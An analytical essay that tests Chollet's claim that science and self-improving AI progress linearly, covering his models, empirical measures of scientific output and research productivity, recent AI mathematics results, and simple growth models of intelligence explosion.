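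He could reply that the pool of discoveries was running low. As the pool empties, the exponential curve bends into an S, and progress is roughly steady near the middle of the S. If effort grows tenfold every 50 years, the rate of progress stays above two-thirds of its peak for about 30 years. The last discoveries are then made in about five years, and the field is finished. A model with a single pool can therefore produce about 30 years of nearly linear progress, but not a century of it.

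An S-curve does fit what Chollet wrote later. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes the summary of the 2017 essay, according to which self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement" (sigmoidal means S-shaped). Crivello answers that civilisation has "already gone exponential". The two shapes also lead to different forecasts, because a linear process never speeds up, while an S-shaped one begins with exponential growth, during which it may improve a great deal.

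None of this rules out linear progress in science. Logarithmic returns do occur. The Global Priorities Institute cites hardware studies in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. Determining whether science as a whole has such returns requires measurement. Chollet presented his model modestly, calling it "something you've read on a random blog", and later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen provides the data he lacked.

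### The self-improving AI in the model

Chollet next imagined an AI that researches AI and rewrites its own code to use whatever it finds. Its first discovery takes a time ΔT and yields an amount of knowledge K. Two factors, both greater than 1, determine what happens next:

- fi is the factor by which impact shrinks from one discovery to the next, so that the Nth discovery is worth K/fi^N.
- ft measures how much knowledge speeds up research. With accumulated knowledge C, the next discovery takes ΔT/(C·ft).

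The rate of progress at the Nth discovery is its value divided by the time it takes:

rate = C·K·ft / (ΔT·fi^N).

The accumulated knowledge C cannot grow without limit, because the values K/fi, K/fi² and so on add up to at most K/(fi − 1). Once C has nearly stopped growing, the AI makes discoveries at a constant pace, but each is worth less than the one before, so the rate of progress falls towards zero.

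This formula is milder than the scenario Chollet said he was modelling. He introduced ft by saying that discovery times would form an exponentially decreasing series, which he called the "intelligence explosion" scenario, but in his formula they level off at a fixed value. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why this matters. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time between improvements shrinks towards zero. A fixed interval prevents this however fast the improvements grow, whereas improvements of constant size are enough if the interval shrinks to zero. Chollet's formula therefore rules out that kind of explosion by assumption, because its discovery times level off.

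His words suggest a different version, in which each discovery divides the time until the next one by ft. Each discovery then multiplies the rate of progress by ft/fi. The table compares the two versions for K = 1, ft = 2 and fi = 1.5, with rates in units of knowledge per ΔT.

| Discovery | Total knowledge | Rate in Chollet's formula | Rate if each discovery halves the time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
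| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 0.42 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 0.07 | 8.88 |

In the last column, the rate rises by a third with every discovery, and the AI makes infinitely many discoveries before 2ΔT has passed. But its total knowledge never exceeds K/(fi − 1), which is 2. The two versions have the same total knowledge after each discovery and differ only in how quickly the AI reaches it.

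The limit on the AI's knowledge therefore comes from the assumption that the value of discoveries shrinks by a constant factor, which makes their sum finite, and not from how self-improvement works. Chollet came close to saying this when he called his result intuitive for anyone who grants that discoveries about intelligence must run out. Many people who expect an explosion would grant that. Yudkowsky's answer about physical limits applies here too, since a limit on the AI's knowledge is reassuring only if it is low.

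How low the ceiling is depends on fi, for which Chollet had no estimate. With fi at 1.5 the ceiling is twice K, but with fi at 1.01 it is a hundred times K. In the second case, with ft still at 2, his formula implies that the AI's knowledge would grow about fiftyfold in the 2.6ΔT after its first discovery, or about two years and seven months if that discovery took a year. Growth would then slow down, as he says it must. He conceded that progress could be "locally exponential" at the start if there were enough big discoveries to make. He treated this as a detail, even though an explosion that ends at a high level would consist entirely of that early phase.

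Chollet also considered an AI with growing computing resources. He wrote that if they grow by the factor fi with each discovery, the AI can progress linearly, and if they grow faster, it can progress faster than linearly. The arithmetic does give a constant rate, but extra computers make the discoveries come sooner without making them more valuable. Total knowledge still cannot exceed K/(fi − 1), so the linear progress would end there.

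Self-improvement can be slow even if intelligence has no ceiling. CITP Blog describes a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence. After a time T, its intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than linearly but has no upper limit. This would be a better starting point than a ceiling for a sceptic arguing that progress is near-linear. Without a ceiling, the outcome depends on how quickly discoveries get harder compared with how much each one speeds up the search for the next. Later models of self-improvement centre on this comparison.

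### New paradigms as a second pool

Chollet recognised that no field has a fixed list of discoveries. The invention of the transistor, for example, created a new subject, what to do with transistors. He granted that such paradigm shifts would invalidate the simple model, and he responded by applying the same model to the shifts themselves. In this version, a growing population of researchers searches a finite pool of possible paradigm shifts. The number of claimed shifts explodes, as the number of papers did, while the impact of each falls exponentially. Their combined impact therefore grows linearly, and so does the pool of discoveries that they open up.

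This is the same inference and has the same flaw. If the search for paradigms follows the square-root rule, the number of available discoveries N grows with the square root of total effort E. Substituting that into I = √(2NE/3) makes total impact proportional to E^(3/4). If effort grew tenfold every 50 years, knowledge would then grow 5.6-fold in the same period, compared with 3.2-fold for a single fixed pool. Under the rules of Chollet's simulation, new paradigms make exponential progress faster until one of the pools runs low.

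The second pool may not be fixed either. Nobody in 1900 could have chosen software engineering as a field, because it depended on machines that did not yet exist. If paradigms make further paradigms possible, the list of possible fields may not be complete at any level. Chollet could say that a universe with finitely many laws contains only finitely many important ideas. Even if so, that would show only that progress ends eventually, not how far along the curve people are now.

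He also left paradigms out of his model of the self-improving AI, which searches one pool until nothing valuable remains. Yet he ended the post by urging human researchers to look for new paradigms instead of small results within the old one, because new paradigms have much more impact. An AI that took this advice could raise its own ceiling. Chollet would presumably doubt that it could, since he contrasted intelligence with imagination and called only imagination "a superpower", but his equations don't represent this difference.

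### A market for discoveries

By 2019 Chollet had a different explanation of why progress stays linear. In his 2012 post, growing difficulty and growing resources happen to cancel out, but he did not explain why two independent quantities should match so well for so long. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said the match is "not a coincidence". He argued that the scientific community expects steady progress, and the resources going into science adjust to maintain it. If people invest less and progress slows, some easier discoveries remain available, and somebody steps in to make them. He compared this to a market for discoveries and ideas.

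A market would explain the match, but it changes what we can infer about machines from the history of science. In the 2012 model, science advances linearly because of how discoveries are distributed, whereas in the market account it does so because society keeps spending just enough to maintain that pace, and different spending would change it. Buyers in an ordinary market also respond to prices. If AI made research a hundred times cheaper, they might well buy more of it, and Chollet gives no reason why they would still want the same amount of progress each year as when every researcher needed a salary and twenty years of education.

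The two accounts also lead to different forecasts. In 2012 Chollet expected science to slow down as its resources grew more slowly. If resources adjust to keep progress steady, that slowdown should correct itself, at least as long as society can keep adding resources.

In the same interview he gave a third reason for steady progress, which he called "exponential friction". He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to accelerate further in proportion. Air resistance would hold it to some top speed, and without air, something else would limit it, such as the speed of light. As sources of friction in science, he listed the work of keeping a growing number of researchers informed of one another's results, the amount a newcomer has to learn before contributing to quantum mechanics, and the cost of experiments once people have done the cheap ones.

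The comparison to a vehicle at top speed fits linear progress well, since such a vehicle covers the same distance every hour. But top speeds vary widely. A jet airliner and a parachutist under an open canopy both meet air resistance, yet the airliner is dozens of times as fast. Friction could therefore explain why science advances steadily, but it would not show that science run by machines must advance at the pace people are used to. Two of the three sources of friction Chollet named, communication and training, might also be much smaller for programs that can copy what they know. The third, the cost of experiments, is harder to reduce. Chollet said that he was offering an intuition and was "not trying to prove anything".

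### Chollet on the pace of progress since 2024

Chollet still distinguishes progress from the volume of research. In a May 2024 post recorded by Willison (2024), he wrote that using language models to produce a hundred times more wordy, uninformative papers would slow science. This follows from his objection to counting papers and patents. His argument applies more to AI that writes up results than to AI that finds them.

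Chollet's own company aims to find them. *Ndea*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator of the laboratory he founded with Mike Knoop, describes the mission as building a "factory for rapid scientific advancement". It gives the goal as "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime" and says that faster progress now depends only on AI that can invent and discover independently. When the laboratory launched, the headline of VentureBeat's *Forget Nvidia* (2025) described its aim as AI that keeps improving on its own "with 'no bottlenecks in sight'".

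This ambition is surprising from someone who had said that improving one part of a system always turns another part into the bottleneck. A mission statement is partly an advertisement, so it is weaker evidence of what Chollet expects than a forecast would be. He may also mean one particular bottleneck, the reliance on human engineers. In a March 2026 interview, *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, he recommended research approaches that can scale without human engineers constantly having to improve them. Removing the engineers would not change the cost of experiments.

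In that interview he also said he expected AGI by around 2030, at about the time of the sixth or seventh version of his ARC-AGI test. He thought the core of AGI might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. Ndea's approach replaces the usual enormous networks with the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, and he put its odds of success at only 10 to 15 percent.

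AI systems have since improved quickly on the third version. ARC Prize reported on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports a score of 99.9 percent with a provider adapter. In the competition for systems that run offline, Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. These results don't contradict Chollet's date, because he expected AI to get through several versions before reaching AGI. The fourth version is due in early 2027, so one new version a year would bring the seventh in 2030. The results also don't show whether progress is linear, since any score with a maximum of 100 percent has to level off.

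Linear scientific progress is compatible with AGI by 2030 and, more surprisingly, with Ndea's mission. Suppose science has the logarithmic returns that Chollet's argument requires. Progress each year then depends on the percentage by which cumulative effort grows. By his figures, effort grew tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. If AI researchers made effort grow tenfold every five years, progress would still be linear but ten times as fast, and scientists would make as much progress in a decade as they previously made in a century.

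## What measurements say about the growth of knowledge

In 2017 Chollet called scientific progress "measurably linear". The measurements disagree with one another, largely because they count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | How it has grown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Journal articles each year | Exponentially, doubling every 12 to 19 years |
| Concepts | Different phrases in a fixed sample of paper titles | Roughly linearly, then hardly at all |
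| Prize-winning discoveries | How scientists rate each decade's winners | Down in physics, up and then level in chemistry and medicine |
| Record life expectancy | Years a newborn girl can expect to live in the leading country | Linearly from 1840, more slowly of late |
| Chip density | Transistors on a chip | Exponentially, doubling every two years |
| US productivity | Output that extra labour and capital do not explain | Linearly since about 1930 |
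| World GDP | The value of what the world produces | Exponentially or faster over the long run |

### Papers and the concepts in their titles

Milojević (2015) found in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* that the number of papers doubles every 16 years in physics, every 12 in astronomy and every 19 in biomedicine. But the number of authors has grown just as fast. Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that papers per author stayed near two for a century. Paper counts therefore mostly reflect how many people work in science, which is why Chollet ignores them.

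Milojević tried to count ideas instead. She split the titles of 20 million articles into phrases, so that "mass-energy equivalence" counts as a different concept from "mass" or "energy". She then counted the distinct phrases in samples of 10,000, each drawn from about 3,000 articles. Because every sample is the same size, publishing more papers does not by itself raise the count. Over the period she studied, the number of papers rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the count of concepts rose only a few times over, on what she calls "linear scales". The two sometimes moved separately. Physicists published a fifth as many papers during the Second World War without narrowing their range of topics, and that range grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was flat. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) confirms the general pattern for research on language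 technology.

Chollet's claim of linear progress may even be too optimistic. Clancy reports that Milojević extended the count to all of science in 2022 and found that the rise had slowed from the 1970s onwards, then stopped and begun to reverse slightly.

However, the count measures the variety within a sample, not the stock of knowledge. If physicists replaced every concept they had with a better one, the count would not change. It can never exceed 10,000, so it could not grow exponentially for long. And a year with more papers contains more samples, so the total number of concepts can rise while the variety of each sample stays flat. Clancy describes a study of the keywords that authors chose for their own papers between 1999 and 2013. The total number of different keywords kept growing, but more slowly than the number of papers. Ideas probably multiply more slowly than papers do, but how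 much more slowly is unclear.

### How important scientists think discoveries are

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet proposed measuring the "temporal density of significance", meaning the total importance of the discoveries made in each period. This density stays constant if knowledge grows linearly and rises exponentially if knowledge grows exponentially. He said that a survey by Michael Nielsen had found the density flat in physics, biology and medicine.

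Nielsen ran the survey in 2018 with the entrepreneur Patrick Collison. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Nanopolitan (2018) quotes their account of the physics survey, in which 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs from 1901 to 1990. In Clancy's reading of the results, physicists rated the 1910s to the 1930s highest and most later decades lower. Chemists and medical scientists rated the second half of the century above the first, and only their ratings within that second half were flat.

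The survey doesn't measure density either. It shows how good a typical prize-winner from each decade is, and the Nobel committees award one prize per field per year however many great discoveries there are. If scientists began to make ten times as many, the survey results might barely change. Clancy replies that winners picked from a larger pool should be better, just as the tallest of a thousand people is usually taller than the tallest of a hundred. This is a fair point, but winners picked from a pool ten times larger need not be ten times better.

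The survey can test whether single discoveries have become exponentially more important. If their importance doubled every decade, and judges chose between two discoveries in proportion to their importance, they would pick a discovery from the 1980s over one from the 1950s eight times out of nine. The judges showed no preference close to this, and the physicists tended to favor the older discoveries.

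The survey stops before the internet changed research. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), this is because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes by then. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of prize-winning papers were less than twenty years old when they won, but by 2015 only about half were. Recent work may be less impressive, or the committees may have a long queue of deserving older scientists.

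### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive. A disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite it and stop citing what came before. To measure this, Park and his co-authors looked at the five years after each paper appeared and counted three groups of later papers: F cite the paper but none of its references, B cite both, and R cite only the references. The paper's score is

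CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. If F is 60 and the other two are 20 each, the score is 0.4.

For a paper with no references, B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with this score in the original data, which a bug in a plotting program had hidden from the published histograms. When they removed these papers, the decline almost vanished. They also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them. They attribute the falling curve to improvements in the databases rather than to science becoming less disruptive.

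Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the similar database was at fault. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which are not expected to cite earlier research. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, which properly recorded the references of 45. After excluding every paper without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. So there probably was a decline, but the original graphs overstate it if Holst and colleagues are right about even some of the perfect scores. Longer reference lists also complicate the measurement, because they give later authors more chances to cite something on the list, but Park and colleagues say their adjustments deal with this.

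*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is hardly a neutral inventory, since Funk, Leahey and Park are among its authors, but most of the 105 studies it lists find a decline in disruptiveness. Some of the studies do not use citations. AI research is one of the exceptions. One study found that it became more disruptive after 2014, although another found that AI patents became less disruptive.

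The inventory's study of 41 million papers found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same, so their total grew roughly linearly. This fits Chollet's guess on the podcast that the average paper matters less and less while the total significance of all papers rises linearly. The study is his best evidence, provided that a break in citation habits is a reasonable sign of an important discovery.

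### Life expectancy

Chollet also wrote that medicine has made linear progress on nearly all its measures for decades. Life expectancy is the most famous example. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by almost three months a year since 1840, from about 45 years in Sweden to about 85 in Japan. The pace stayed nearly constant through the arrival of clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and heart surgery. It has since slowed, and Japanese women gained only about two and a half years between 2000 and 2024, when the old pace would have given them six.

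Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age adds about eight years of life. If life expectancy rises by three months a year, gaining those eight years takes 32 years. Steady linear progress in adult life expectancy therefore requires death rates to fall exponentially, halving about every three decades. Chollet could correctly call this progress linear, and Yudkowsky could correctly call it exponential.

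### Research effort and computer chips

Economists have studied the same question by comparing what research produces with what it costs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. To test this, Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate by the number of researchers and check whether the result changes over time. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of university-educated men. This gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

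Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year. They added up the relevant research spending of some forty chip firms and equipment makers, including ones that have since disappeared. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) illustrates this by saying that if 1,000 scientists could keep Moore's law going in 1971, it later took 18,000. Broader or narrower definitions of chip research put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold. Productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year in research on raising crop yields and on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity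 has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed somewhat.

The steady progress in these figures is exponential, though people often cite them as proof of Chollet's thesis because exponentially growing resources produced steady progress. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a given *percentage*, and admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Between 1971 and 2014, Moore's law took chips through 21 or 22 doublings, which multiplied the number of transistors by about three million. If an idea is instead defined as a fixed number of extra transistors, each researcher was producing about 160,000 times as many ideas in 2014 as in 1971.

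Comparing growth rates avoids the problem of what counts as an idea. Chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort (35 percent a year against 6.8), so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. That ratio is an estimate of the returns parameter *r*, the number of doublings of output for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For American productivity, which has grown at about 1.4 percent a year since the war while research effort grew at about 4.3 percent, *r* is about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, even though *r* was far higher for chips.

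### Productivity in equal steps

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity growth was never exponential. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), which *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as a multiplier that makes labour and capital more productive. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the growth left after accounting for extra workers and equipment.

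Philippon finds that American TFP, set at 1 in 1947, has since risen by about 0.025 every year. The growth rate was therefore 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when TFP had reached 2, and 1 percent after 60. Economists have puzzled for decades over this slowdown. On Philippon's account, the percentage fell because TFP kept rising by the same amount each year while the total grew.

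He tested the two patterns by using each to forecast TFP from earlier data. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's. Since chance can make exponential growth look linear for a while, he also simulated 5,000 economies whose productivity really did grow exponentially. In only 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those with a slowdown, the linear model outperformed the exponential one by as much as it had in the American data.

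This is stronger support for linear growth than anything in Chollet's post, but only within an era. Over the long run, Philippon finds that the steps themselves grew in sudden jumps:

| Period | Yearly rise, as a percentage of the 1930 level |
|---|---|
| Before 1650 | about 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 |
| Since 1930 | 4.2 |

The early figures come from British income per person and rest on what Philippon calls "heroic assumptions". If they are roughly right, productivity has risen in a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, with the latest about forty times as steep as the first. Philippon links the jumps in slope to technologies with many uses, such as electricity. AI could plausibly be another such technology, so someone who accepts all his evidence could still expect the slope to change again.

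### The objection from world GDP

In a reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says the claim that self-improving systems make only linear or S-shaped progress is "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale." He adds that such growth would have been impossible unless every input the economy depends on had either kept up or been replaced. People found ways around the bottlenecks, so the economy did not run out of wheat in the year 1200.

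Crivello makes a similar case with GDP *per person*, so population growth cannot explain the result. His curve shoots upwards within the last 500 of roughly 10,000 years of civilisation. He argues that progress seems slow only because people look at it over a single lifetime. For most of history, someone could have travelled a century into the future and barely noticed a difference.

On this timescale Philippon's steps and Crivello's curve agree, since both accelerate. They differ over recent decades, when GDP and knowledge can diverge for several reasons. One is that firms invest in more equipment when TFP rises, so in the standard model that Philippon uses, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output per worker by about 2.8. If the number of workers doubles too, GDP rises 5.7-fold. Over the 40 years that American TFP took to double, that would be growth of more than 4 percent a year, which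 looks exponential even though TFP rose in equal steps.

GDP also rises when old knowledge spreads. Taiwan's total factor productivity increased about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, while it was catching up with richer countries and could adopt knowledge they already had. Much knowledge also has no price. Most theorems will never noticeably raise anyone's income, and general relativity didn't for decades.

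Chollet's claim about science therefore holds, even though his general claim does not. This may matter less than it seems, because people who worry about an intelligence explosion are concerned with what machines will be able to do. Transistor counts and economic output are closer to that than the depth of our understanding of physics.

### Why the pace might stay constant

There are three competing explanations for why so much more research has brought so little acceleration. Chollet prefers the first, that the easy discoveries have already been made. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* warns that this "low-hanging fruit" explanation is so intuitive that it may mislead. It has misled people before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson announced that all the more important fundamental laws of physical science had been discovered, a few years before relativity and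 quantum mechanics.

The second explanation is that researchers need more training, which Chollet listed as a source of friction. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Ben Jones showing that inventors now file their first patent later in life and work in larger teams.

Yudkowsky favours the third, which is that people run science badly, though he allows that physics may be running out of discoveries.

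Bad management cannot fully explain the fall in research productivity. Chip makers had good reason to spend their research money well, since a firm that fell behind would lose its customers, yet their research productivity fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues found a decline in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined. It would be odd if seed companies, chip makers and universities had all become worse managed at much the same time, though universities may well waste talent on grant applications. But institutions and money clearly have some effect. Milojević found that the range of topics in American physics began to expand rapidly in the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and America increased its spending on science.

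The explanations have different consequences for machines:

- **Fewer easy discoveries.** This would carry over, because it is a fact about the problems and not about who works on them. But which discoveries count as easy depends on the researcher. A machine that can search a billion chemical structures will find some problems easy that no chemist could attempt.
- **Heavier training.** This would mostly disappear, because developers can copy a trained machine. Training the first copy may be very expensive, but the second costs almost nothing.
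- **Badly run institutions.** Machines would not need tenure or grant committees, though large groups of them could have trouble coordinating, and they would still have to work with human institutions that approve drugs or pay for laboratories.

If training and institutions account for much of the slowdown, the history of science is weak evidence about how fast machines would progress. It is much stronger evidence if the discoveries themselves have become harder.

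### Mathematics since 1920

Mathematics is a good test case because it needs no laboratory. In the 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that it was "not advancing significantly faster today than it did in 1920". He offered no measurement, but few mathematicians at the time could have proved him wrong.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

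Chollet could fairly object that 722 manuscripts measure volume. The 372 problems are harder to dismiss, because they were already open before the model began. Some later results were also significant. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how hard certain logic problems are. Many other results in computer science depended on it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers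 found simpler proofs within days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November.

Chollet's sentence was defensible in 2017, but it is false for autumn 2026 if progress is measured by how quickly old problems are solved. It is harder to say whether mathematicians *understand* their subject much better. In a blog post of 25 November, Scott Aaronson described an AI-assisted result that would have been among the best of 2025, and said he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

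At least in mathematics, much of the slow progress must have come from the limited number, time and training of mathematicians. A new kind of researcher found hundreds of results in a few weeks. It should have found very little if mathematics had run out of things within reach of known methods.

This pace may not last. The famous problems solved in 2026 had been accumulating for decades, and the Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. Once a model can solve a certain kind of problem, it will clear the backlog quickly, and after that it can only solve new problems as they arise. The near-simultaneous refutations by OpenAI and Anthropic seem to fit this pattern, as though the problem had come within reach of a whole generation of models at once. In Philippon's terms, clearing a backlog raises the level of knowledge once, after which growth returns to its old slope. A lasting change would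 be a new slope, like the one that began in 1930.

So far the evidence fits a harvest of accumulated problems at least as well as a lasting rise in the rate of discovery, though the harvest is unusually rich, since experts had worked on some of these problems for generations. Several harvests in a row, each by a stronger model, would be hard to distinguish from a lasting rise for some years. Three comparisons would help. If a model of fixed strength keeps finding results at the same cost, the supply of solvable problems is not running low. If mathematicians in 2028 are mostly proving theorems that depend on those of 2026, the new results have opened up further work as well as closing old questions. Problems first posed in October 2026 or later have had no time to accumulate, so how long they stay open would show the pace of mathematics once the old stock is gone.

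## When self-improvement produces an explosion in theory

Chip makers hired more engineers because customers bought more chips, but better chips could not do the engineers' work. AI systems could do AI research, and better software would then amount to more researchers, because the same computers could run more copies or smarter ones. In simple models, whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter *r*, the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

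### The rule for a closed loop

Let V be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do in a year on a fixed stock of chips, and let E be all the research effort so far. In suitable units, the definition of *r* gives V = E^r. If the software does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to V, so

dE/dt = V = E^r.

Starting from E = 1, the solution for any *r* other than 1 is

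V = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(r/(1−r)).

When *r* is below 1, V eventually grows in proportion to t^(r/(1−r)). Progress is exactly linear at *r* = 1/2 and quadratic at *r* = 2/3. When *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, with V = e^t. When *r* is above 1, V becomes infinite at a finite date, t = 1/(*r* − 1).

The case of *r* = 1/2 shows why. Cumulative effort must then quadruple for V to double, but software that is twice as good works only twice as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If V starts at 1 and the first doubling takes a year, V is 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven, a gain of 1 every year. With *r* = 2, cumulative effort must rise by only 41 percent for V to double, so each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

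| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Form of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.67 | 1.41 | 75 years | Quadratic |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14.5 years | Ninth power of time |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 years | Infinite after 16.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |

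The boundary at *r* = 1 matters less than the mathematics suggests. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 14.5 years at *r* = 0.9 and 7.7 years at *r* = 1.1. That is a big difference, but during the first few doublings it would be hard to tell whether *r* was above or below 1. The difference in time between *r* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, neither of which produces an explosion, is far larger.

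If effort instead grows from outside the loop, because a rising population or budget increases cumulative effort at a steady percentage rate *g*, then V = e^(rgt). This is exponential for every positive *r*, and *r* affects only the rate. American productivity, with an *r* of about 0.3, can therefore grow exponentially for as long as the country keeps adding researchers at a steady percentage rate, whereas a closed loop with the same *r* would grow more slowly than linearly.

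The contrast partly vindicates Chollet's simulation of science, whose square-root law corresponds to *r* = 1/2. Under that law, a machine whose research effort grows only as fast as its own discoveries allow makes exactly linear progress until few discoveries remain.

### What Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Chollet assume about returns

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in design ability, amounts to saying that *r* stays at or above 1 for many generations of machines. If every generation takes the same time to design and improves on the last by the same percentage, growth is exponential, as with *r* = 1. If more intelligent machines also finish their designs sooner, or improve by a rising percentage, *r* is above 1.

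Chalmers's evidence is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and argues that a fairly small difference in design capacity led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and the first would apply to almost any example Chalmers could have chosen, because one case cannot show what happens over a long series of improvements.

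*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the size of the returns as an open problem and uses the first nuclear reactor to explain it. In Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite, k was the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to in the next round of fission. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If k had reached 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

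Yudkowsky says plainly that he is not arguing by analogy, and k is not the same thing as *r*. A pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which in the growth model happens at *r* = 1. He uses the pile to sort opinions into three groups:

- **Fizzle.** Returns are logarithmic, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back log(w). With w at 1,000 units the return is 6.91, and reinvesting it raises the next return only to 6.915. This is like an *r* that falls towards zero.
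- **Combustion.** The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, and AI joins in as one more contributor. Growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.
- **Explosion.** An AI can reinvest in larger and faster "brains" and better basic algorithms, which people never could, and so it grows much faster than human civilisation did.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, with *Homo erectus* in between. If each gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more selection than the last, the second half of that increase should have taken far longer than the first, but he observes that it did not take ten times as long.

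The inference is some evidence against logarithmic returns, but it can't establish that *r* is above 1. Evolution's effort came from outside the loop, because smarter hominids did not make natural selection any stronger. Equal steps for equal effort would mean an *r* of 1 only if the steps were equal in research ability, and nobody knows how to measure the research ability of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". His longer version considers two objections, that what is hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, and that only a species whose evolution went well could study the record.

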